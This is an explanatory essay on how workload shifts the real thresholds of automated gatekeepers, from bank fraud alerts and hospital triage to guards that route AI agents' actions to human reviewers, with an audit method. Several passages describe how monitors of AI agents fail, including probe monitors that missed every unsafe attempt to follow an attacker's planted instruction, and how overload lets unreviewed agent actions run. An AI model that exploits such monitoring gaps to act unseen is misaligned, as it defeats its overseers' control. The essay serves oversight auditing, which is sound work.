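# How capacity pressure shifts the standards of automated gatekeepers, and how to audit the shift

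## What a moving standard is

An automated gatekeeper is a system that accepts or refuses items one by one, or escalates them, which means sending them to a person to decide. Banks use gatekeepers to screen payments, social platforms use them to screen posts, and software companies use them to screen the commands an AI agent proposes to execute. Hospitals and organ-allocation networks also have them, usually in the form of a scoring rule that doctors and coordinators work with.

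Each gatekeeper has a stated standard, the acceptance rule written in its policy or specification. Each also depends on a limited supply of staff, beds, time or computing power. When the work exceeds that supply, the standard in use can change even though nobody has changed the stated one. An audit has to establish what the standard was, whether it changed, and whether volume caused the change.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

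Most gatekeepers give each item a numerical score and compare it with a cutoff, called the threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a simple version for AI coding agents. A guard program assigns each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below the threshold run automatically, and the rest wait for a human reviewer.

The guard can make two kinds of error. A miss is a dangerous action that scores below the threshold and runs. A false alarm is a safe action that scores above it and takes up a reviewer's time. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Turan gives a false alarm a weight of 1, letting through an action that needed approval a weight of 5, and letting through one that the guard should have blocked a weight of 50. An operator who chose different weights would want a different threshold.

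A score can rank cases well and still lead to bad decisions once a threshold is applied. One common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item outscores a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations to predict whether it would carry out an instruction planted by an attacker. One monitor reached 0.92 on this measure, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had required 40 unsafe cases in advance and so treats the test as too small to settle the detection rate. Because a threshold can miss its intended error rate even without heavy load, as happened here, an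 auditor needs a baseline from a period of low load before attributing errors to capacity pressure.

The number to look for is the operating threshold, the score or severity at which the system actually changes its decision. It may differ from the number in the specification. Often the specification has no number, only a phrase such as "refer suspicious transactions", so the operating threshold is the only precise standard.

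### Load, capacity and the default outcome

Capacity is the amount of work the system can handle in a period. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) gives as examples a screening programme that can perform at most fifty follow-up MRI scans a day and a fraud team that can review only a fixed number of transactions by hand. Load is the work arriving or waiting, relative to that capacity, so it rises when more items come in and also when half the reviewers are off sick.

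*Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) lists several ways queueing researchers measure load: the number of jobs in the system, the number assigned to each worker, the amount of unfinished work and the share of capacity in use. It separates these from extended load, which measures how long the pressure has lasted. One hospital study in the review found that workers sped up when load first rose but slowed down after a long stretch of overwork, so an audit that records only today's queue can miss the effect of sustained overwork.

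Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI-written drafts. In their model, waiting times grow without limit once arriving tasks require as much human time as is available. A bank that must clear payments within seconds, or a hospital with a patient waiting in the corridor, cannot let the queue grow, so some items will get less examination or none.

An item's default outcome is what happens to it when nobody has the capacity to examine it. In many monitoring systems, the item passes. Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, study fraud detection in which an inspector who does not select a payment on arrival never returns to it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) considers the same default for AI-generated answers, where reviewers check the top of a ranked list and wrong answers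 further down stay exposed. In other systems, the default is a refusal or a wait. Overload harms the people the gatekeeper was supposed to protect when unexamined items pass, and applicants who deserved approval when they fail.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor scores items between 0 and 1, the scores are spread evenly over that range, and reviewers have time for only the 50 highest-scoring items each day. The cutoff is 0.95 on a day when 1,000 items arrive and 0.975 on a day when 2,000 arrive. Reviewers examine an item scored 0.96 on the first day but skip an identical item on the second, even though no one changed a rule.

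The general formula is

t = F⁻¹(1 − K/N)

Here t is the operating threshold, K is the number of items that reviewers can examine in the period, and N is the number that arrive. F is the cumulative distribution of the scores, so F(s) is the share of items that score s or less. Its inverse, F⁻¹, converts a share to a score. The share of items above t is 1 − F(t), so N × (1 − F(t)) items score above t. Setting that number equal to K and solving for t gives the formula. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F(s) is s and t is 1 − K/N. If K is at least N, reviewers examine everything and capacity sets no threshold.

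| Arrivals (N) | Capacity (K) | K/N | Threshold (t) | Item scored 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | examined |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0.025 | 0.975 | dropped |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.975 | dropped |

Hassanzadeh and colleagues derive this threshold for payment fraud. *Adaptive KDE for Real-Time Thresholding* (Butvinik, Boateng and Hackmon, 2026) uses it for financial-crime alerts at the software vendor NICE Actimize. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar "capacity-matching threshold", which flags just enough people to fill the available places. Such a threshold may not be the best one.

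How far the threshold moves depends on how the scores are distributed. Real risk scores tend to bunch at the low end. If the share of items above any score s were (1 − s)², the same doubling of arrivals would move the threshold from about 0.78 to 0.84, more than twice the distance in the even case.

The rule also sets no fixed level of risk. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies the review of AI answers under a fixed budget, points out that only the order of the scores affects the selection. If all the scores changed but their order stayed the same, reviewers would get the same items. Whether an item is reviewed therefore depends on what else arrived that day.

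Many operators state a fixed cutoff, and load then has no effect on the operating threshold until capacity runs out. Suppose the stated cutoff in the same example is 0.90. At 400 arrivals, 40 items score above it and reviewers examine them all. At 500 arrivals, 50 items do, which is the most reviewers can examine. Beyond that point, if reviewers work from the top of the list, the operating threshold rises above 0.90 as volume grows. Data from low-volume months would show no drift.

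If reviewers instead take items in order of arrival, a threshold set too low uses up the inspection budget early, and high-scoring payments that come later get no inspection, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues note. If 2,000 items arrive and the cutoff stays at 0.95, 100 items qualify but reviewers reach only the first 50, so whether an item scored 0.96 gets reviewed depends on when it arrives. Fraiman and Fraiman correct for limited capacity by multiplying the detection rate by the share of flags that staff can process, assuming that those flags are chosen at random. If a monitor flags 80% of the bad items and staff can process half its flags, the effective detection rate is 40%.

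### Four ways load changes a decision

The moving cutoff is one of four routes by which load enters:

- The threshold moves, as in the worked example.
- Items take an exception route around the stated procedure, as when a hospital's triage committee never convened and beds went first-come, first-served, according to an Idaho clinician whom Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, interviewed.
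- Reviewers pay less attention to each item, which Turan models as a reliability that falls once escalations exceed what a person can absorb.
- The machine computes differently, because servers group requests into batches, and Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, found that a change of batch occasionally flips a language model's refusal of the same prompt.

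Load drift is any change in the operating threshold, or in accuracy, that follows load and that the stated standard does not provide for. Load can cause drift in several ways at once, and the effects may run in different directions. Research on human work under pressure gives good reason to expect such mixed effects. *What's in a Queue?* (2026) summarises the usual finding as faster work when the system is busier, with a possible slowdown from fatigue at very high load, and adds that busy workers hand more requests to others when they can. Delasay and colleagues reject the search for one predominant response. They cite a study in which hospital stays lengthened as beds filled, shortened when doctors began discharging patients early, and lengthened again above 93% occupancy. The average effect across all levels of load in that study could be near zero.

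The threshold and attention routes can be hard to tell apart from outside. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance is high enough. The cutoff equals the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of how quickly checking removes errors and how much harm an escaped error does. A longer queue makes the reviewer's time more valuable, so the cutoff rises and more drafts pass unchecked. No software setting has changed, and the reviewer need not be tired or careless. The model assumes a rational reviewer, however, and real reviewers may respond less neatly.

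### Two things that look like load drift

Case mix is the make-up of the arriving items, and it can change along with load. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.95 and 1,000 items arrive on each of two days, but on the second day a fraud campaign doubles the share that score above the threshold. Alerts rise from 50 to 100, but the standard is the same, since an item scored 0.96 raises an alert on both days. Butvinik and colleagues warn that even a small shift in scores can cause such a jump if a fixed cutoff that was in a sparse part of the distribution ends up in a crowded one. In the worked example, reviewers saw 50 items on both days even though the standard moved. Counts of flagged items therefore can't show whether the standard has moved, so the auditor has to check whether the same item would have been treated differently on the other day.

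The two changes often happen together. Bartolucci and Vivo give peak-hour customer service and end-of-quarter reporting as examples of periods that are both busier and harder than usual. They also work through a case in which the arrival rate stays fixed and only the mix gets riskier. Riskier drafts take more human time, so the queue lengthens and the reviewer's cutoff rises from an error chance of about 11% to about 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error gets a check in the easier period but not in the harder one. A change in case mix can therefore cause load drift as well as imitate it, so finding one does not rule out the other.

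An announced change of policy can also look like a moving standard, because some standards openly depend on load. The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage during the COVID-19 pandemic set out guidelines for allocating life-saving resources that would apply only after the Ministry of Health declared an emergency due to shortage. A stricter threshold after such a declaration would follow the stated standard.

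But an announcement does not always give an auditor clear criteria to check against. Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, reviewed 31 US state plans for crisis care and found clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility in only 16. The 23 clinicians whom Butler and colleagues interviewed reported that official declarations had little effect on their work, and several felt they had been working in crisis conditions long before a declaration, or without one. An audit therefore needs both the date the policy changed and the date decisions changed.

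### What "silent" means

Load drift is silent when the people it affects, and often the people responsible for the system, cannot see it in the stated standard or the usual reports, even if no one is hiding it. Health researchers similarly distinguish explicit rationing, which follows published rules, from implicit rationing, which staff do informally as they work. Wang, Bail and Traynor (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework of Implicit Care Rationing in Australian Long‐Term Aged Care*, describe implicit rationing as "often invisible to consumers and audit bodies". In their examples, a nurse skips the assessment after a treatment, or a physician with a full schedule postpones a non-urgent scan.

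In the worked example, the monitor's reports would look reassuring on both days, showing 50 items examined, no backlog and no change to the rules. The share of examined items that turned out to be real violations might even rise on the busy day, because reviewers would see only the highest scores. Neither the sender of the item scored 0.96 nor anyone harmed by it would learn that the standard had moved.

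An operator that records a risk cutoff separately from the cut that capacity allows can count the risky items that staff did not examine. Butvinik and colleagues argue that the two should be kept apart because "capacity does not determine where risk begins or ends", only how much of the risky region staff can act on. Their own method still starts from the capacity cut, then shifts it to a nearby gap in the scores. With a recorded cutoff of 0.90, the busy day's log would show 200 items over the cutoff and 150 of them unexamined, compared with 50 unexamined the day before. An operator that stores only the top 50 items could not report these counts.

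## When the standard should depend on load

An operating threshold that rises on busy days is not necessarily a fault. When slots are scarce, giving one to this applicant takes it away from a later one, and a sensible rule accounts for that. The auditor's first task is therefore to ask whether the standard may change with load at all.

### The value of keeping a slot

Operations researchers call this problem admission control. Applicants arrive one at a time, the gatekeeper learns each one's value on arrival, and a refusal is final. Let V(s) be the total value that the gatekeeper can expect from future applicants with s slots open. Accepting someone worth v brings in v but leaves only s − 1 slots for everyone still to come. The best rule is to accept if

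v ≥ V(s) − V(s − 1)

The right-hand side is the expected value of keeping the slot.

Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and two more applicants will follow the present one. If one slot is open after the present applicant leaves, the gatekeeper should take the next applicant only if they are worth more than 0.5, the average value of the last applicant. That happens half the time, and applicants above 0.5 are worth 0.75 on average. Otherwise the gatekeeper waits and gets 0.5 on average. So V(1) is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. With two slots open, the gatekeeper takes both later applicants, so V(2) is 1. With no slots open, V(0) is 0.

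The threshold for the present applicant is therefore 0.625 with one slot left and 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 with two. An applicant worth 0.5 should get a refusal in the first case, because the slot is worth more if kept. In the second case, accepting brings in 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125 in total, against 1 for refusing. The same method gives the other thresholds:

| Applicants still to come | One slot open | Two slots open | Three slots open |
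|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.5 | 0.305 |

The threshold rises with the number of people expected and falls with the number of open slots, so it depends on load by design.

*A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1972) gives the general solution. There are n workers and n jobs, and the jobs arrive one by one. Each worker has a number p, and giving that worker a job worth x earns px. The best policy divides the range of job values into n intervals and gives a job in the jth interval to the worker with the jth lowest p. Admission is the special case in which each open slot is a worker with p = 1 and every other worker has p = 0. Giving a job to a worker with p = 0 means refusing it.

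Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, in *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems*, restate the recursion that produces the boundaries between intervals. If a(j, n) is the jth boundary when n jobs remain, and F is the distribution of job values, then

a(j, n+1) = ∫ z dF(z) + a(j−1, n) × F(a(j−1, n)) + a(j, n) × [1 − F(a(j, n))]

where the integral runs from a(j−1, n) to a(j, n). Each boundary is the expected value of the job that the jth worker will get from the n jobs after the present one. The three terms cover the possible values of the next job. If it falls in the jth interval, this worker takes it. If it falls lower, a lower-ranked worker takes it and this one moves down a rank. If it falls higher, a higher-ranked worker takes it and this one keeps the same rank. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the single boundary with two jobs remaining is 0.5, and the recursion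 then gives 0.375 and 0.625 with three.

Later work keeps the same structure for more complicated problems. In *Reoptimization in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem* (2026), items differ in size, and the rule accepts an item if it is no larger than a limit that depends on the remaining capacity and time.

### Slots that become free again

In these models a filled slot never reopens, whereas hospital beds and reviewers become available again. Miller (1969), in *A Queueing Reward System with Several Customer Classes*, studied a system with several servers and several classes of customer that bring different rewards. Customers arrive at random, and service times follow the same exponential distribution for every class. Moretta and Ziedins (1998), in *Admission controls for Erlang's loss system*, state Miller's result as a set of reserves. The operator turns a class away once the number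 of free servers falls to that class's reserve. Less valuable classes have reserves at least as large as those of more valuable classes, and the top class has a reserve of zero, so the operator admits its customers whenever a server is free.

The effect appears even with one server and two classes of customers, worth 2 and 1 each. The operator earns most by accepting everyone as long as the more valuable customers arrive less than once per average service time. Above that rate, it earns more by refusing the other class, even when the server is idle. For example, when two customers of each class arrive per service time, accepting everyone earns 1.2 per service time, while accepting only the valuable class earns 1.33. An auditor who finds refusals despite spare capacity may therefore be seeing capacity sensibly reserved for more valuable customers.

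The reserves don't need much fine-tuning. Moretta and Ziedins tested non-exponential service times, with arrivals ranging from 0.8 of capacity to more than twice capacity, and simple reserves came within 0.2% of the best possible return. They caution that simple reserves may not be optimal in systems with more than one link, such as a network of hospitals.

### What equal treatment costs

The efficient rule treats identical applicants differently depending on when they arrive. *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (Arsenis and Kleinberg, 2022) describes a firm that interviews candidates in turn for one job and lowers its threshold as the season goes on. A weak candidate can be hired only late in the season, while a strong candidate is better off early, because by the end the firm may already have hired someone. A fixed threshold removes the weak candidate's disadvantage in arriving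 early, but the strong candidate is still worse off arriving late.

They also show how to compute the best rule that gives equally good candidates the same chance at any position. Applied to three applicants, one slot and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Rule | Expected value | Slot left empty | Chance if worth 0.9 (first / last) | Chance if worth 0.4 (first / last) |
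|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold (0.625, 0.5, 0) | 0.695 | 0% | 100% / 31% | 0% / 31% |
| Best fixed threshold (0.455) | 0.659 | 9% | 100% / 21% | 0% / 0% |
| Equal chances (above 0.382) | 0.573 | 17% | 45% / 45% | 45% / 45% |

The equal-chance rule works by lottery. While the slot is open, it accepts a qualified first applicant 45% of the time, a qualified second applicant 62% of the time, and a qualified third applicant every time. The rising odds exactly offset the falling chance that the slot is open. Someone who saw all three applicants in advance could expect 0.75, so this rule secures about three quarters of the ideal. Arsenis and Kleinberg prove that, if the gatekeeper knows the distributions of values, an equal-chance rule can always secure at least half of the ideal. The guarantee fails if the gatekeeper must fill the slot, which is a serious problem for a hospital that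 would never let a lottery leave a usable bed empty.

Most real gatekeepers that care about equal treatment use a fixed threshold instead. *Static pricing for multi-unit prophet inequalities* (2020) gives the usual reason, that a fixed price does not depend on which customer turns up. It is also easier to publish and to check. Arnosti and Ma (2021), in *Tight Guarantees for Static Threshold Policies in the Prophet Secretary Problem*, calculate what it costs when applicants arrive in random order and the gatekeeper knows the distributions of their values. With k slots, the best fixed threshold always secures at least this fraction of the ideal:

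1 − e⁻ᵏ kᵏ / k!

That is 63% with one slot, 73% with two, 87% with ten and 96% with a hundred. The efficiency case for moving the threshold during a period is therefore strong for a unit with two beds and weak for an operation with hundreds of places.

The threshold still has to be set correctly, and Arnosti and Ma show that with five or more slots, it is enough to make the expected number of qualified applicants equal the number of slots. This is the capacity-matching threshold from the example of the 50 daily reviews. An operator can therefore apply one threshold to everyone this week and set a higher one for a busier week. Their example is COVID-19 vaccination in New York, where strict eligibility rules led to wasted doses and broader rules then led to a scramble for appointments.

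A fixed threshold looks much worse if the operator can't rely on random arrivals. In *Time Fairness in Online Knapsack Problems*, Lechowicz, Sengupta and colleagues (2023) consider a cloud provider that knows only the highest and lowest possible bids per unit of computing, and the bids may arrive in the worst possible order. If the highest bid is five times the lowest, no fixed threshold can guarantee more than a fifth of the best possible total, but a threshold that rises as the machines fill guarantees about 38%. Under these conditions, no useful rule can make a job's chances fully independent of its arrival time, even if the provider knows how many jobs are coming and the mix of bids.

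One proposed compromise is for the provider to hold the threshold constant over a stated range of utilisation and let it move outside that range. Customers can then rely on a flat price most of the time. By setting the width of the range, the provider explicitly trades equal treatment against total value, and an auditor can check whether the provider kept to the stated range.

### Where the argument stops

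All of this assumes that slots can run out. If there are at least as many slots as applicants, V(s) − V(s − 1) is zero and load gives no reason to refuse anyone. It also matters which resource is scarce, which in an AI monitor that flags actions for human review is the reviewer's time. Load can justify changing which actions the reviewer sees, but it does not by itself justify letting unseen actions run, because letting them run uses none of the reviewer's time.

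The values also have to be comparable, and decision-makers may not know how to compare them. Butler and colleagues interviewed an Idaho clinician who had to choose between very sick patients already in the hospital and less sick patients in a small hospital four hours away, whose location might put them in more danger. The clinician had no scoring system that could account for all of this.

Even with comparable values, the gatekeeper needs a defined objective. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) varies the objective from the total benefit to the benefit of the worst-off recipient, for a resource that can be divided among n recipients. If the goal is the total, a gatekeeper that knows the distributions can always secure half of what perfect foresight would achieve. If the goal is to protect the worst-off every time the process runs, the guarantee falls to 1/n, which an equal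 split achieves with no information. A threshold that is best for total benefit may be a poor choice under another objective, so an operator who defends a moving standard as efficient has to say which objective it served. The operator also needs a forecast of arrivals. Goldenshluger and colleagues note that the 1972 policy does not apply when the number of arrivals is unknown, although later researchers have extended it to that case.

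Legal rights also limit when a standard should depend on load. If a law entitles everyone who meets certain conditions to a benefit, a staff shortage may make applicants wait, but it doesn't matter to one applicant's eligibility how many others apply. The admission rule takes into account what later applicants would lose, while an entitlement holds regardless of that loss. Similarly, if the law requires a firm to report every transaction that meets a given level of suspicion, the firm does not comply by reporting only the fifty most suspicious.

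Finally, the formula takes capacity as given, when someone may have chosen it badly. With three applicants to come, a second slot raises the expected total from 0.695 to 1.195. If the operator could have added that slot for less than 0.5 in the same units, adding it and accepting more people was the better response to load. Similarly, the best rule for allocating too few hospital beds doesn't explain why there are too few. Idaho had some of the most limited intensive care capacity in the United States, according to MuckRock's *Idaho COVID-19 surge drove patient transfers, strained out-of-state hospitals, new data shows*, and its hospitals were already transferring many patients in the months before the state declared a crisis in September 2021.

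### Crisis standards of care

Hospitals have a formal way of letting the standard depend on load. Under a framework from the US Institute of Medicine, which *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* summarises, they move through three levels:

- At the conventional level, patients get usual care. *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* (2021) defines this as care with the standard spaces, staff and supplies.
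- At the contingency level, the hospital adapts and redistributes its resources, but care remains functionally equivalent to usual care.
- At the crisis level, equivalent care is no longer possible, and the hospital directs care toward the greatest total benefit for the population.

At the crisis level, a triage team also takes over allocating scarce resources, partly to make the process fair and partly to spare bedside clinicians from rationing care to their own patients.

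Idaho used the system in 2021 and 2022. A hospital or group of hospitals first had to formally request resources, according to Idaho Reports' *What do crisis standards of care mean for Idaho* (2021). The director of the state's health department then decided, with advice from a large committee and other state leaders. The first declaration covered the northern hospitals. Boone (2021), in *Idaho enacts crisis hospital care standards amid COVID surge*, reported that the department "quietly enacted" it on a Monday and announced it on the Tuesday, so the public did not know for a day that the standard had changed. The state later extended the declaration to all of Idaho.

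The statewide declaration ended on 22 November after 67 days, but the north stayed at the crisis level and the rest of the state moved only to contingency (KISU, 2021). Another declaration, covering part of the state, followed in January 2022. It began to wind down when hospitals reported a return to contingency operations, and the director then reconvened the advisory committee (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, *Idaho deactivates crisis standards of care as conditions improve*, 2022).

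### A plan that hospitals nearly used

In spring 2020, six Boston-area hospitals used Massachusetts's scoring rule to score their intensive care patients in case ventilators or staffed beds ran out. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) studied these hospitals in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. A patient received 1 to 4 points for the severity of organ failure, using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), and another 0, 2 or 4 depending on how poor their long-term prospects were. Patients with totals of 1 or 2 had the highest priority, those with 3 to 5 had intermediate priority, and those with 6 to 8 had the lowest.

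The rule fixed the order of patients but let the cutoff vary with the shortage. A patient with a SOFA score of 8 (2 points) whose doctor expected death within five years (2 more) would have had 4 points. Riviello and colleagues modelled two shortages among the 244 patients on ventilators. If the hospitals had been 30 ventilators short, everyone with 5 points or fewer would have received one, including this patient. If they had been 140 short, the cutoff would have been 2 points and this patient would have gone without. The plan provided for both decisions, though an outsider who saw only the decisions might suspect drift.

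The hospitals added enough beds and ventilators that nobody had to allocate them by score. The state published its scoring rule on 7 April and revised it during the surge, on 20 April, after advocates objected that counting existing illnesses would disadvantage people with disabilities and racial minorities. The revised rule used a doctor's estimate of life expectancy. The hospitals did not switch to it until 28 April, so for eight days they scored patients by a different standard from the published one.

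The scores of the 498 patients with complete data gave some support to the objection about race. Twelve of 79 Black patients (15.2%) fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of 419 others (8.1%). The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers compared Black patients with white patients alone or looked across all three priority groups. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no significant link between race or ethnicity and priority in 1,127 patients at two other hospitals.

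Larger studies raise a more serious problem with the organ-failure score. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined 95,549 intensive care patients and found that Black patients died less often than white patients with equivalent scores. The score therefore overstated their risk and would have lowered their priority. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 patients in which three severity scores, including SOFA, overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. These results are compatible with the finding of no difference at the two hospitals, because two groups can have the same spread of priority scores even when one is more likely to survive than its scores suggest. Equal scores would still put that group at a disadvantage.

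Riviello and colleagues point out that if poverty or racism has made some people sicker, even a perfectly accurate score would widen the gap by favouring the healthiest patients. They therefore compared the score with a random lottery. First-come, first-served is not an obvious alternative. *Assessment of Disparities* reports that health workers and the public largely agree it is an undesirable way to allocate scarce care.

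### A plan that the state activated

Idaho did declare a crisis. Butler and colleagues interviewed only four clinicians there, so their accounts can't represent the whole state. One had helped write the guidelines so that a triage process would share the burden of rationing, but found that the burden "fell pretty squarely on the point-of-care providers". Another doubted that the declaration would offer much protection in a lawsuit. Clinicians in other states may have the same worry, since nine of the 31 state plans that Romney and colleagues reviewed lacked assurances about legal authority.

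One Idaho clinician also described a shortage of epinephrine, a drug used to restart the heart, while crisis standards were in force. Staff still attempted resuscitation on every patient who wanted it, whatever the prognosis, because nobody had given them guidance on doing otherwise. This was the reverse of load drift, since the state had announced a new standard but clinicians kept applying the old one.

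## Finding caps and emergency thresholds

Idaho changed its standard by public declaration. An operator short of staff can instead change a software setting, and outsiders may never see the change. The setting may be an alert cap, a fixed limit on how many items a monitor can flag in a period, or a score cutoff that someone moved in an emergency. Such settings let suspicious payments go unexamined at U.S. Bank and led software at YouTube and Meta to remove posts that no person had reviewed.

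### U.S. Bank's alert caps

US banks must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading reporting rules or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The stated standard does not depend on how many investigators a bank employs. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describe how U.S. Bank fell short of this standard.

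From 2004 the bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace, which ran two kinds of check. The first, Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. The second, Queries, was a set of 22 rules for detecting signs of suspicious activity. An investigator reviewed each alert to decide whether the bank should file a report.

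Security Blanket produced a fixed number of alerts a month. The vendor had recommended this setup instead of a cutoff based on risk level, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The bank reduced the number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. A high-scoring account could therefore trigger no alert simply because other accounts scored higher, as in the example of the 50 daily reviews.

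The bank also capped six Queries, chosen because they produced the most alerts. These rules were useful, since their alerts had historically led to more reports than Security Blanket's.

Another setting limited alerts without looking like a cap. Once an account had produced an alert, the Queries could not produce another on it for 90 days, even if the new activity was highly suspicious or the first alert had led to a report. Such a rule can stop investigators from opening the same case twice, but here it also hid accounts the bank already had reason to watch. FinCEN cites a 2013 review of only three Queries, which found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The Department of Justice puts the number at up to 6,000.

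Even when the system raised an alert, the bank might not review it. A June 2013 review of wire transfers found alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The bank's internal records link these settings to staffing. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and still only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee noted that the number of Query alerts worked was "increasingly based solely on staffing levels". In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The anti-money-laundering officer projected that alerts would rise by 47% and law enforcement inquiries by 123%, and asked in April 2010 to discuss hiring. FinCEN found that the chief compliance officer instead fitted the monitoring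 to the existing staff.

An auditor can often spot a cap in the output even if nobody mentions it. A capped rule tends to produce the same number of alerts each month even when the number of transactions varies, while the lowest score that triggers an alert moves up and down. If a rule has a fixed cutoff and no cap, that score stays steady and the number of alerts varies.

### How a below-threshold test works

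From 2007 U.S. Bank checked what its caps left out with below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of items that had fallen just short of an alert. An auditor can run such a test in six steps:

1. Find the operating threshold for each rule and period, using the lowest score that produced an alert.
2. List the items that scored just below it and draw a random sample.
3. Have investigators review the sample by the usual procedure, preferably mixed with ordinary alerts so that they don't know which are which.
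4. Calculate the share that leads to a report, with a margin of error.
5. Calculate the same share for items just above the threshold. If the two are similar and high, the threshold is splitting cases of about equal risk, and something other than risk probably determined where it sits.
6. Sample the next band down, and continue until the share is low enough that the operator can defend leaving those items unexamined.

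In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a report. The Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%. If half the items just below the threshold deserve a report, the threshold is too high by almost any standard of risk.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps. Its anti-money-laundering officer had written in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to review more alerts.

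In 2014 the bank hired a consultant, who repeated the exercise. The consultant sampled 68 accounts that Queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits, and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). For Security Blanket, the result was 21 of 97 (22%). If the samples were random, their small size gives wide 95% ranges, about 28% to 50% for Queries and 15% to 31% for Security Blanket. The consultant also used a looser criterion than the bank had, since not every unexplained alert ends in a report.

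A below-threshold test's result applies only to the band of scores it sampled. Items just below the threshold are usually the most suspicious of those left out, so it would be wrong to apply the 50% rate to everything the caps suppressed. When the bank later reviewed old transactions, 24,179 new alerts led to 2,121 reports, or about 9%. That review also covered other failures, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests how quickly the yield can fall.

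A single test also can't show that load moved the threshold. Seeded cases and replay tests check this more directly. Seeded cases are test items with known answers placed in the live stream, and replay tests run the same items again under a different load.

### What the caps cost

In October 2015 the bank agreed to a consent order with its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The order required a look-back, a new review of old transactions. Each part of the look-back covered only six months, while the caps had lasted at least five years. The look-back led the bank to file the 2,121 late reports, on more than $700 million in transactions.

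FinCEN attributes 1,528 of those reports, covering over $318 million, to alert suppression. Most of the others concerned money transfers by people who weren't customers. The bank had never put these transfers through its monitoring system, so they had no scores and a below-threshold test would not have found them.

The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 reports if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 a month from April 2006 to December 2008, instead of reducing it to 500. The higher limit would have produced at most 16,500 extra alerts over those 33 months, so at least 3% of them would have led to a report. A manager could reasonably question whether that yield justified the extra work, but the bank also did not act when its own tests of the Queries found that about half the cases called for a report.

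FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million and the OCC one of $75 million. The bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. These sums overlap, because the bank could satisfy FinCEN's penalty by paying $70 million to the Treasury while its parent paid what it owed under the agreement. They also cover other violations, including about 5,000 inaccurate reports of cash transactions, so they do not measure the cost of the caps alone.

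In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and the OCC had warned the bank several times against basing caps on the size of its staff.

### US rules on staffing and alerts in 2026

The examination manual of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which brings together federal bank regulators, still addresses this practice. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, examiners verify that a bank has enough staff to review its alerts, and the volume of alerts "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" lets a bank consider staffing along with other factors. The OCC (2025) introduced separate baseline procedures for community banks, but examiners still use the manual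 for additional procedures where a bank's risks call for them.

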